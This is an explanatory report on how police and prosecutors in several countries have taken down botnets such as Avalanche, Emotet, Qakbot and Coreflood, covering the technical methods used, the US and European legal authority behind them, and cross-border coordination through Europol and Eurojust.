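# International police takedowns of botnets and malware networks, and what they imply for acting against AI infrastructure

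## What is a botnet, and what does a takedown do to it?

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The computers are infected with malware, which is software that runs against the owner's interests and without their consent. Since about 2010, police and prosecutors in many countries have worked together to disable botnets in operations they call takedowns. In a takedown, investigators cut the operator off from the infected computers or disable the servers and domain names the network depends on. The owners may notice nothing, and the malware often remains on their computers afterward.

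On November 12, 2026, American officials announced that they had removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized the US domain names through which criminals delivered and controlled it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Such operations are of interest beyond policing because governments have rarely had to switch off software running on other people's machines in dozens of countries at once. A government might use the same tools against an AI system that nobody could direct or stop.

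The FBI, Europol and Eurojust took part in all of the main cases, the takedowns of Avalanche (2016), Emotet (2021) and Qakbot (2023). The FBI is the federal investigative agency of the United States. Europol, the European Union's police agency, helps national forces share intelligence and coordinate operations, but makes no arrests itself. Eurojust does similar work for prosecutors and judges.

### From an email to a command server

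Emotet usually reached its victims through an email that looked like an invoice, a shipping notice or news about COVID-19. Some of these emails seemed to come from a person in the recipient's own contact list. According to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), the email carried a Word document or a link to one. When opened, the document might prompt the reader to "enable macros", which are small programs that a document can contain. Agreeing ran the hidden code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the first Emotet file came from a distribution server, typically a web server that the gang had broken into, apparently without the owner's knowledge.

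An FBI agent described the next stage under oath in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The malware contained a list of dozens of servers. Roughly every fifteen minutes, it made the infected computer try to contact each of them in turn, which is called beaconing. Once a connection was open, the computer could receive the operators' instructions, such as to install a newer version of Emotet or to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. A server that an operator uses to send such instructions is called a command server. In 2017 an Emotet infection disabled the network of a North Carolina school district for about two weeks and cost it more than $1.4 million.

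The infected computer starts the connection to the operator's server. This suits criminals because home routers and office firewalls generally allow outgoing connections and block unexpected incoming ones. Takedowns exploit a weakness in this design: malware of this kind accepts commands from any server that responds at the right address with the right encryption keys, so police can do a great deal by changing which server responds or by making sure that none does.

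### What operators sell

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later rented it to other criminals, who used it to install their own malware. Malware that mainly does this for paying customers is called a loader.

Qakbot's operators were in the same trade, and the FBI could see some of what they earned. In a case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's (2023) warrant application, a company hit by the Conti ransomware group paid a ransom of about $100,000. The next month, about $48,000 in Bitcoin arrived at an address that a Qakbot administrator had supplied. This is a single case, but if the split was typical, providing access paid about as well as the extortion itself. Between October 2021 and April 2023, the administrators collected fees on ransoms that totaled about $58 million.

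Other operators deal in stolen passwords. In June 2026 the Dutch Police reported finding more than twenty million login credentials in an operation against two credential-stealing programs, Amadey and StealC. The November operation that targeted Gootloader found 6.4 million more stolen credentials, according to Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Criminals also use botnets to send spam, and those using Avalanche sent over a million emails with harmful attachments or links every week. The operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of devices, gave or sold other criminals access to people's home networks, according to Ireland's cyber security center, NCSC Ireland. Criminals sometimes sell the botnet itself to other criminals, according to the Canadian federal police, the RCMP (2025).

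This division of labor makes loaders attractive targets for police. Conti, REvil, Black Basta and several other ransomware groups used Qakbot to get into their victims' networks, so one operation against it could inconvenience all of them, though the groups could also switch to another loader.

### Addresses, names and relays

An IP address is a numerical address used to route traffic on the internet. People mostly use domain names, such as example.org, which a kind of directory called the domain name system translates into IP addresses. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com or .de. Registrars register those names for the public, usually for an annual fee.

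If a botnet uses a domain name instead of a fixed address and police seize the server behind it, the operator can point the name at a new server. The infected computers will then connect to the new server without needing an update. But a registry or registrar can take the name away.

Operators therefore add layers of protection, the simplest being relay servers. Emotet and Qakbot each had three tiers of servers. The two outer tiers only forwarded encrypted data, while the third sent the commands. Emotet's outermost tier was mostly hacked web servers, and Qakbot's was victims' own computers, on which the operators had installed an extra module. Avalanche also used infected machines as the entry points to a layered network of relays (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020, *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*). An investigator who traces an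 infected computer's traffic will therefore tend to reach another victim's machine.

Another protection is the domain generation algorithm, a rule built into malware that produces many domain names, of which the operator needs to register only one to regain contact. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) notes that the rule generally takes the current date and time as its input, so the operator and every infected computer can work out the same names independently. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, tried 250 new names a day. After defenders began blocking them, its creators raised the number to 50,000 a day, spread over about a hundred domain endings, and the defenders had to block every one. But once analysts have extracted a fixed rule from the malware, they can compute next month's names as easily as the operator can. *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets*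 (2022), from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, reports that less than 1% of the 800,000 names in the Avalanche case were already registered, so most of the work there consisted of keeping the operators from registering the rest.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected computers pass orders to one another instead of getting them from a central command server. This makes the botnet harder to take down, because there is no single point to shut off. Authorities in the United States and three European countries disrupted one such botnet, Sality, on August 31, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026).

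### Four ways to break the connection

*Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2022) describes a takedown as a process that takes months to years, much of it spent identifying the infected machines and studying how the malware communicates. Investigators then choose from four basic actions, and large operations combine them.

Police can seize a server by removing it or taking control of it where it stands, which stops orders from passing through it. They may also gain evidence, as when Dutch police found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords that Emotet had stolen. INTERPOL's *'Avalanche' network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports that police seized 39 servers in that operation, while another 221 went offline without a formal seizure after abuse notices were sent to hosting providers, the companies that rent out servers. But the infected computers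 keep trying to connect, and the operator can rent replacement servers. If the malware has a spare address on its list, or a fresh domain name to try, contact resumes.

Seizing or blocking domain names changes the directory that computers use to find a server, rather than the server itself. A registry can make a name stop resolving, so any computer that looks it up is told that no such name exists. *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012), a paper for people who draft such orders, calls this "seize and take down". The registry can also reserve names that the malware generates but nobody owns yet. This is fast, but the infected computers fail to connect and no one learns where they are. It also doesn't help against malware that finds its servers by IP address, as Emotet and Qakbot did.

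A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to identify infected computers. They redirect the computers' traffic to it, so that the traffic no longer reaches the botnet's operator. Usually they do this by taking over domain names, though Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) also lists feeding false information to a peer-to-peer network and diverting traffic through changes to internet routing. Shadowserver, a nonprofit foundation, operates sinkholes and sends the resulting lists of infected addresses to network owners and national response teams, who can then warn the victims.

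A sinkholed computer is still infected, which is easy to miss although the organizations involved state it plainly. In *Avalanche* (2016), published on the day police announced the operation, Shadowserver hoped that the victims were now shielded from this group of criminals but added that "they are still infected with one or more families of malware". INTERPOL also told users, with "not" in capitals, that the action would not clean their machines.

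That condition can last for years. Defenders sinkholed Conficker in 2009 and its creators eventually abandoned it, yet nearly a million machines still carried it six years later (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*). Such machines remain open to other attackers and keep trying to contact their old operator. In March 2009 the defenders made two small errors in blocking Conficker's domain names, which let the attackers reach part of the botnet and move it to a tougher version. Whoever opens a sinkhole therefore has to keep it running, with no obvious end date. Shadowserver was still sinkholing Avalanche's malware in 2022.

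Only the fourth action changes anything on the victim's computer. A law-enforcement file is a program that police write and deliver through the botnet's channels to disconnect or remove the malware. The Emotet file replaced the malware's encryption keys and list of servers, so that infected computers contacted police servers that forwarded nothing. The FBI wrote an uninstaller for Qakbot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* states that the operation did not affect other malware already on the machine. The Emotet operation had the same limit. That is a serious gap for a loader, whose purpose is to install other malware. Emotet itself reappeared in the last quarter of 2021, when Shadowserver saw a rise in TrickBot infections. TrickBot's operators had once been among Emotet's customers, and TrickBot was now downloading new copies of Emotet.

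A file also reaches only computers that are switched on and contacting the server. By February 19, 2021, more than three weeks into the Emotet operation, about 2,000 computers in the United States had received the file, while investigators had listed over 45,000 as infected. None of the four actions removes the people in charge. That requires arrests, and police made five in the Avalanche operation.

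### Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot compared

Part of the gap between 2,000 and 45,000 may come from how investigators count. They see IP addresses, and many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one infected computer can appear in the logs many times. Asghari and colleagues warn that such counts can be off by a factor of ten within days. Sality gave its operator at most about a million machines, but investigators have linked more than 11 million addresses to it over the years. Counts can also be too low, because a home router may put several computers behind one address.

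The time span matters as much. In the warrant application, the FBI's figure of about 700,000 Qakbot computers refers to infections active between September 2022 and June 2023. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) gives almost the same number for the operators' database, which ran from July 2019 to August 2023. The number of countries in an operation also varies by source. For Avalanche, INTERPOL gave 30, while the U.S. Department of Justice mentioned investigators and prosecutors from more than 40. The last row of the table is therefore only a rough guide to size and should not be used as a ranking.

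It is clear who led the takedowns of Avalanche and Qakbot, but less clear who led Emotet's. Eurojust listed authorities from eight countries, though CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops' hacking in Emotet disruption* credits the Dutch police with the decisive action inside the servers.

| | Avalanche | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 30, 2016 | January 2021 | August 2023 |
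| Lead authorities | Prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg, Germany | Shared among eight countries; Dutch police took the decisive step | FBI and federal prosecutors in Los Angeles |
| Main technique | Seizing, blocking and sinkholing more than 800,000 domain names | Taking over the servers and sending out a law-enforcement file | Redirecting traffic to FBI servers, which delivered an uninstaller |
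| Scale | At least 500,000 infected computers on any one day | About 1.6 million computers, April 2020 to January 2021 | About 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States |

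## What court orders let police seize domains and servers and reach infected computers?

Redirecting strangers' internet traffic or sending commands to their computers is usually a crime, so police needed legal authority for most of what they did to Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot. In the United States, prosecutors combine several court orders because no single one covers a whole takedown. Each order binds a different party, such as a hosting provider, a domain registry or the botnet's operator. These orders matter well beyond the United States, partly because the .com registry is in Virginia.

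### Warrants for servers

The most familiar order is the search warrant, which lets agents remove a server from a data center. To get one, an investigator swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit. A judge issues the warrant if those facts show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime or property used to commit one.

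Police often prefer to copy a server rather than seize it, since copying need not alert the operator. A federal law on stored communications, 18 U.S.C. 2703, lets a judge order a hosting provider to produce the copy. In the Justice Department's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), an FBI agent sought complete images of Qakbot servers, including their memory, from four providers. Each provider would have ten days to comply and could not tell its customer for up to a year. The agent needed probable cause to get the contents. Most other records required only specific facts showing that they were relevant to the investigation, and basic subscriber details required only a subpoena.

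The proposed order covered data that the provider held in the United States and abroad. Its reach depends on whether an American court has power over the company, so a host with no American presence can ignore it. Investigators then usually need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for it.

### Why American courts reach every .com name

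Prosecutors seize domain names under forfeiture law, treating them as property used to commit a crime, which the government can take. If a judge finds probable cause and issues a seizure warrant, agents serve it on the registry or registrar, which changes the domain's entry so that it leads to a government server or nowhere. The owner has no part in this and may find out only when the domain stops working.

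An American judge can order Verisign, the American company that runs the .com and .net registries, to change a domain's registry entry. This works even if a gang in Moldova registered the .com name through a registrar in Hong Kong and pointed it at a server in Russia, because the name still depends on that entry. The judge has no such power over the German registry that runs .de, though an order to an American registrar might still work if that registrar sold the name.

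American agencies use this power often. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized domains to cut off access to QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. The department announced similar seizures against Gootloader in November.

Forfeiture works less well against malware that uses a domain generation algorithm. Most of the domain names the algorithm will produce next month are not yet registered, so there is no property to take. Prosecutors can instead seek a civil injunction that covers those names.

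### Recording who makes contact

Investigators obtain a pen-trap order to record the IP addresses of infected computers that contact a police server. Congress designed these orders for recording the phone numbers of outgoing and incoming calls. They cover only routing information, so investigators may log where a message came from but not its contents.

The test for a pen-trap order is easy to meet. The application names the government lawyer and the investigating agency, and the lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. The judge does not weigh the evidence behind that statement. In the 2015 case against the banking malware Dridex, prosecutors planned to pass the recorded addresses to the Department of Homeland Security, Shadowserver and a security company so that someone could warn the victims. The order's reach depends on where the recording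 takes place. In the Emotet case, the U.S. Department of Justice expected to need pen-trap orders only for police servers in the United States.

### Suing the operator

Two federal statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1345 and 2521, allow the Attorney General to sue for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Section 1345 covers fraud, and section 2521 covers illegal interception of communications. Malware that steals banking passwords as people type them can fall under both. A botnet that only floods websites with traffic seems harder to bring under either statute.

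According to the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion*, from the Dridex case, prosecutors need evidence that the defendants are committing the fraud or interception, or are about to. Courts disagree on whether probable cause is enough or the violation must be more likely than not. But the government does not have to prove irreparable harm, which a party seeking an injunction ordinarily must. The court may then take whatever action "is warranted to prevent a continuing and substantial injury".

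The injunction formally binds the operators, but they are unlikely to obey, so its practical effect comes from its instructions to other companies. In the Dridex case, prosecutors asked the court to make six companies and organizations redirect traffic to government computers. They also asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. Their reason was that the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours and had already done so after an earlier takedown. The defendants would hear about the case afterward by courier, email, chat message and a notice on government websites.

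Prosecutors relied on the same statutes against Avalanche in 2016 and against the spam botnet Kelihos in *United States v. Levashov* (2017). All of these cases were modeled on one from 2011.

### Coreflood

Coreflood was a program that stole banking passwords and other data. By 2008 it had infected about 378,000 computers, according to Krebs on Security (2011), a security news site. On April 11, 2011, federal prosecutors in Connecticut sued thirteen unidentified people as John Does.

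The next day agents seized five command servers under search warrants and the botnet's 29 domain names under a seizure warrant. A restraining order let the government run two substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted one, the server replied with a command that stopped Coreflood from running. This worked because the malware was old and did not verify the source of its commands, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). An FBI official called the operation the first of its kind in the United States, as eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* reports.

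The government limited its intervention against Coreflood. Its servers did not send the stop command to computers abroad. The command did not remove the malware, so Coreflood started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, and the servers had to send the command again. The FBI offered to uninstall Coreflood, but only for victims whom it could identify and who consented in writing.

The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that the botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% overseas in the first ten days. These figures are based on how often infected computers made contact, which is only a rough guide to how many there were. Computers overseas never received the stop command, so most of the decline probably had other causes. One was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which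 allowed antivirus companies to catch up with it. The FBI had also begun warning victims.

The stop command was still useful, because it halted the theft while people cleaned their computers. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to stop the loss of data. The case settled less about the law, because none of the thirteen defendants had appeared in court by the time prosecutors asked for a longer injunction. Nobody had therefore argued that the government lacked the power to send the command.

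### Microsoft as plaintiff

A company can ask for similar orders without police involvement, and Microsoft has done so repeatedly since February 2010, when it sued 27 John Does in the Eastern District of Virginia. Its legal grounds differ from the government's. According to the Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*, they include the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims of hacking sue. Microsoft broadly argues that the malware corrupts Windows and that the criminals misuse its name, so the botnet injures Microsoft as well as the computers' owners. A third statute, the All Writs Act, allows a court to order outsiders such as registries to help carry out its orders.

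Microsoft files a complaint under seal and asks for a restraining order before the operators know about the case. The registry then points the domain names at servers Microsoft controls. Microsoft notifies the defendants by email and online publication, and if nobody responds, it can ask the court to make the transfer permanent. In Microsoft's case against the ZeroAccess botnet, the court also ordered 45 American internet providers to block their customers from connecting to a list of IP addresses.

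For a botnet that depends on .com names, this can achieve much of what a government injunction does. But Microsoft generally has to prove irreparable harm, and it cannot obtain search warrants or arrest anyone.

### One judge for computers in many districts

Taking over a domain name changes where an infected computer's messages go. In the Dridex case, the Justice Department argued that this was neither a search nor a seizure under the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, because the owner's computer would work exactly as before. On that view, no warrant was needed. But when the FBI wanted to delete malware from hundreds of privately owned routers in December 2023, the Justice Department accepted that this would "meaningfully interfere" with the owners' property and asked for a warrant.

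Until 2016 such a warrant was hard to get. With a few exceptions, federal judges could authorize searches only within their own districts, and a botnet could have victims in all 94 districts.

In September 2013 the Justice Department asked the federal judiciary to change Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. It wanted to address botnets and a problem that had come up that year in Texas, where Judge Stephen Smith refused to let investigators hack a suspect's computer because they could not say where it was. After public comment and hearings, the Supreme Court adopted the amendment on April 28, 2016. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block it, but Congress did not pass them. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* records that the change took effect on December 1.

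The botnet provision is Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It allows a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters, to let investigators search "electronic storage media" from a distance and take or copy what they find there. The media may be inside or outside the judge's district, provided the judge has authority in some district "where activities related to a crime may have occurred". There are three further tests:

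1. The investigation concerns a violation of 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5). The usual charge under it is knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization.
2. The media are "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization". A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which prosecutors take to include anything connected to the internet. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information.
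3. The computers are in five or more districts.

Almost any sizable botnet will pass these tests. The routers in the 2023 case belonged to the KV Botnet, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to hide their location. The FBI's affidavit addressed the tests in only a few sentences: the routers were online, malware had impaired their integrity, and they were in more than five districts.

The agent still had to show probable cause. The request covered only routers in the United States and only 14 days, although the FBI could repeat its commands during that time. The FBI would notify owners through their internet providers, but asked to delay this by up to 60 days to avoid alerting the hackers. The Qakbot warrant, *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2023), likewise applied only to victims' computers in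 the United States. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an operation on hacked routers in more than 23 states, and the court documents came from a single district in Pennsylvania.

### The objections of 2016

Most opponents worried about privacy. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched "particularly", and they doubted that a warrant for thousands of unknown computers could do so. *Digital Searches and Seizures*, a Congressional Research Service overview, lists this and other objections. Opponents feared that government malware might destroy data or spread. They also feared that prosecutors could seek out a friendly judge, who would hear only the government's side and might not understand the technology. Owners, they warned, might never learn of the search, since officers had only to make "reasonable efforts" to tell them.

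The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2016) added that the new rule would authorize searches abroad that bypassed mutual legal assistance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the committee that drafts the rules to reject the proposal and leave the matter to Congress.

The department mainly answered that the amendment concerned only venue, meaning which court hears a warrant application. The Justice Department's *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* argued that every search would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and that investigators could already search several places under one warrant. The department also said that the law had long allowed searches of victims' property, and that it would be "strange if the law forbade searching the scene of a crime". It conceded that online operations could never be free of unintended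 consequences, but said that it tested its tools beforehand and that the harm done by criminals had to be considered too. Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, denied that the change authorized any search, at home or abroad, that was not already lawful. To concerns that owners might not be notified, the drafting committee replied that they did not always learn of physical searches either.

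The change mattered more than the point about venue suggests, although that point is legally correct. The department had itself told the committee that going to 94 courts was "impossible as a practical matter". If so, the venue rule determined whether the department could get nationwide warrants of this kind at all.

The committee left the constitutional questions to future cases, and the critics' worry seems strongest here because few such cases may arise. Courts mostly rule on searches when a defendant challenges the evidence, but the operator of a foreign botnet rarely appears in an American court. An owner whose router was only cleared of malware has little reason to sue. The critics' fear of searches abroad has less support, at least in the KV Botnet and Qakbot warrants, where the government limited its requests to machines in the United States.

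### The Dutch power to hack

Dutch police have had an explicit power to break into computers since March 1, 2019, when the Computer Crime Act III took effect. A prosecutor gives the order, but only after an investigating judge has authorized it in writing. The suspected crime must be serious enough to allow detention before trial, it must gravely disturb the legal order, and the investigation must urgently require the break-in. Police may copy data or make it inaccessible only if the crime also carries a maximum sentence of at least eight years or is on a government list, which includes several computer crimes. An order lasts up to four weeks, and the prosecutor can seek an extension.

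Rule 41 refers to searching, seizing and copying, so American prosecutors have to describe deleting malware as a form of seizure. The Dutch law lists making data inaccessible as a separate purpose, but it applies to a device that the suspect uses. That clearly includes a command server the gang has rented, but less clearly a victim's laptop. The American botnet provision was written with victims' computers in mind.

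Canada has given a comparable task to an intelligence service. In May 2024 a Federal Court judge allowed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service to alter and destroy botnet data on infected servers, home routers and household devices in Canada, according to The Hacker News' *Canada’s Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026). The service acted under its power to reduce threats to national security, not a police power to search for evidence. The public learned of the warrant in June 2026.

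### Asking the host instead

Police can also get servers taken offline without a court order. Anyone may send a hosting provider an abuse notice, a message reporting that a customer is using a server to cause harm. Most providers' contracts let them suspend such a customer. In the Avalanche operation, providers took far more servers offline in response to abuse notices than police seized. Sending a notice doesn't require probable cause, and it can reach a provider in another country in seconds.

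But the provider may ignore it, and some hosts profit from customers whom others would turn away. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued a hosting company, Pricewert, which did business as 3FN. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009), the FTC asked for a restraining order without advance warning to the company. The court granted the order, and the companies that connected 3FN to the internet cut it off.

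Even a cooperative provider can spoil an investigation, because an abuse notice comes with no order to keep quiet or preserve evidence. A host that received complaints about a Dridex server forwarded them to the customer, as hosts normally do, and asked for the malware to be removed. The FBI later found three of these notices in an email account that it linked to Andrey Ghinkul, one of the gang's alleged leaders. The notices helped identify him as an administrator of the server, but they had also alerted him that someone was watching it.

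## How do police in many countries come to act on the same day?

No international body can order a takedown, so an international takedown is a set of national operations that start together, and most of the work is coordinating them. If a botnet's command servers are in Amsterdam and Frankfurt, Dutch and German police each need authority under their own country's law to act against the servers there. Eight countries took part in the Emotet operation, and for seven of them Eurojust lists a prosecutor's office or a court alongside the police.

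Police forces have to start together because an operator who loses half of the servers can use the other half to move the botnet. The Dridex gang could do this within a day. A force that arrives two days late may find that the operator has already wiped the server.

### What Europol and Eurojust can do

Europol mainly collects and shares information. National forces send it their findings, its analysts look for connections, and it must tell a country without delay about any case elsewhere that concerns that country. This helps against botnets because police in Vilnius and Paris may be studying different servers of the same gang without knowing it. Europol also gives national forces technical and financial support, and it can provide a command post for the takedown itself. Investigators ran the last three days of the Avalanche operation from its headquarters in The Hague, according to Shadowserver.

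Europol cannot seize a server or search a house. *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which set out its tasks, states that Europol "shall not apply coercive measures in carrying out its tasks". Europol also needs the agreement of any country where it takes part in an operation.

Eurojust brings together the prosecutors and judges who can obtain or issue the necessary orders. Each EU country has a representative there, and Agence Europe's *In response to growing global nature of crime, Eurojust steps up cooperation* mentions twelve liaison prosecutors from outside the EU and contact points in 82 countries. Eurojust's *Coordination meetings and centres*, from its report on 2023, describes meetings where prosecutors, investigating judges and police agree on who will take which measures and how to get around legal obstacles. On the day of the operation,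 Eurojust can open a coordination center, a set of secure rooms and video links that participants use to follow events in each country. If a search in one country turns up a server in another, the prosecutors can prepare a new request at once and pass it to a colleague from that country. Eurojust cannot overrule a national court that refuses.

Eurojust held 102 coordination meetings on cybercrime in 2025 but opened only three coordination centers for it, according to its *Coordination meetings and centres* for that year. There may have been more than three joint operations against cybercrime, since police can also coordinate from Europol or their own offices. As of Eurojust's 2023 report, its fastest center took three days to set up, after Italy requested it in May 2023 for a money-laundering case. The investigation itself was presumably well advanced by then.

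In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed new laws for Europol and Eurojust. It complained in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that national forces often see only part of a criminal network and struggle to coordinate their investigations. The plans include a round-the-clock service at Europol and semi-permanent "judicial coordination platforms" at Eurojust for complex cases (Hambückers and Kaztaridou, *European Commission publishes criminal justice package to strengthen EU cross-border enforcement*, 2026). Such a platform might suit Operation Endgame, which since 2024 has carried out a series of operations against loaders and other malware. According to Agence Europe, the draft still gives Europol no coercive powers, so even if it worked faster, it would have to wait for national police and judges. Papers listed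 by the Austrian Parliament show that EU governments were still discussing the Europol proposal in October.

### Moving evidence across borders

Investigators need evidence before anyone can set a date, and that evidence is often in another country. The oldest way to get it is mutual legal assistance. A request usually passes through a central office in each country before it reaches a local prosecutor or court, and there is generally no fixed deadline for an answer. European and American investigators typically need this process to get evidence from each other's territory.

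Most EU countries have a quicker procedure among themselves, the European Investigation Order. A judge or prosecutor fills in a standard form, and the receiving country carries out the measure as it would in a case of its own. The measure must be necessary and proportionate, and the issuing country must allow it in similar domestic cases. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European investigation order, mutual legal assistance and joint investigation teams*, the receiving country has up to 30 days to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out, and must treat it as promptly as a similar case at home. An order that took the full four months would be far too slow if the operators replace their servers every few weeks.

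Both procedures are still widely used. eucrim's *Eurojust Annual Report 2025* reports that investigation orders featured in 48.1% of Eurojust's open cases that year and mutual legal assistance in 29.7%. A single operation can need both. Eurojust's *Cybercrime* describes how the agency coordinated assistance requests, investigation orders and European arrest warrants during the same days in 2025, when police in five countries acted against the online drug market Archetyp.

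Countries can avoid much of this paperwork by forming a joint investigation team. They sign one agreement, and their investigators can then share evidence without a separate request each time. If French police copy a command server in France, their Dutch colleagues on the team can study the copy and use it in the Dutch case. Europol can propose or join a team, and Eurojust can help fund it. But the agreement does not make a Dutch warrant valid in France, so French police still have to seize the French server.

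Eurojust supported 412 of these teams in 2025, and the number working on cybercrime rose by half from the year before. It evaluated 67 teams and found them effective against cybercrime because they could adapt as a case changed, according to Agence Europe's *Eurojust wants to adapt joint investigation team practices*. Eurojust was assessing a method it promotes and funds, but the teams' growing use suggests that prosecutors find them worth the effort.

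### What the new rules would change

Three newer sets of rules are meant to speed up access to electronic evidence across borders. They could shorten the investigation before a takedown, but none would let a court in one country order a takedown in another.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation is the only one in force. Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send an order directly to a service provider in another, usually without involving the provider's home country. The provider has ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Denmark does not take part.

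The rules cover hosting companies and domain registrars, the businesses that matter most in a botnet case, according to it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*. Within ten days, a German prosecutor could learn who rented a server in the Netherlands, instead of waiting up to four months for an investigation order. A preservation order could stop the evidence from disappearing in the meantime. But the regulation covers only data that the provider has already stored when the order arrives, as Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains. Police need some other legal power to watch infected computers connect to a server or to shut the server down. Shortly before the rules took effect, many countries had yet to pass the necessary legislation or name the responsible authorities, as Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One is approaching* reports.

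The *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would extend some of this beyond the EU. It would let investigators ask a registrar abroad directly who had registered a domain name, and ask a provider abroad who its customer was. It would also speed up help between governments in emergencies. The protocol adds to the Budapest Convention, the main existing treaty on cybercrime, which was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU. The Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

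Fifty-two states have signed the protocol since 2022, but only four have ratified it, and it needs a fifth before it can take effect. Even then, investigators will not always be able to send an order to a foreign provider without involving its government. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Hungary and Costa Rica, two of the four, will require foreign investigators to notify local prosecutors whenever they send such an order to a provider there. Emergency requests to Hungary may go straight to a police cooperation center, with a copy to the chief prosecutor's office. For a takedown, this emergency channel may matter more than the registration records, since criminals can register domains under false names.

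The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could reach furthest, but it is also the least certain to help. It would give police a treaty under which to request electronic evidence from countries such as Russia and China, which never joined the Budapest Convention. The UN adopted the new convention in December 2024, and 96 countries have signed it, though the United States has not. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists those three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and includes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the signatories.

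A treaty that makes it easier for countries to request evidence from each other helps Russia make requests as well as receive them. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft protocol that would add offenses such as extremism and allow more electronic surveillance. The EU, Britain and Norway want proof that the existing rules leave a gap before anyone adds to them. If the offenses Russia proposes were added, democracies might treat all requests under the treaty more cautiously, including those about botnets.

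### From shared intelligence to a day of action

A joint operation usually starts as one country's case. Once the investigators find that the servers, victims and suspects are spread over many countries, they bring in Europol. The Avalanche operation started as a German case about four years before the takedown.

Police first exchange intelligence, which is information that helps them decide where to look but may not satisfy a court. In the EU they can do this through an operational task force, a temporary group of countries that Europol supports. The task force's members may then open their own criminal investigations and form a joint investigation team to gather evidence (Council of the EU, 2025). These investigations matter because a tip from a foreign police force may not be enough for a warrant. Someone in each country has to turn it into a case that a local judge will accept.

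Prosecutors then have to agree on who does what. Two countries may want to try the same suspect, and at least 4.3% of Eurojust's open cases in 2025 involved such conflicts or the transfer of a case from one country to another. Police can also disagree about timing. One force may want to watch a server for another six months to identify the people behind it, while another wants to seize it now because victims are losing money every day. An early seizure may ruin the first force's investigation. Neither Europol nor Eurojust can impose a decision, so the countries have to bargain, and the slowest case can hold up all the others.

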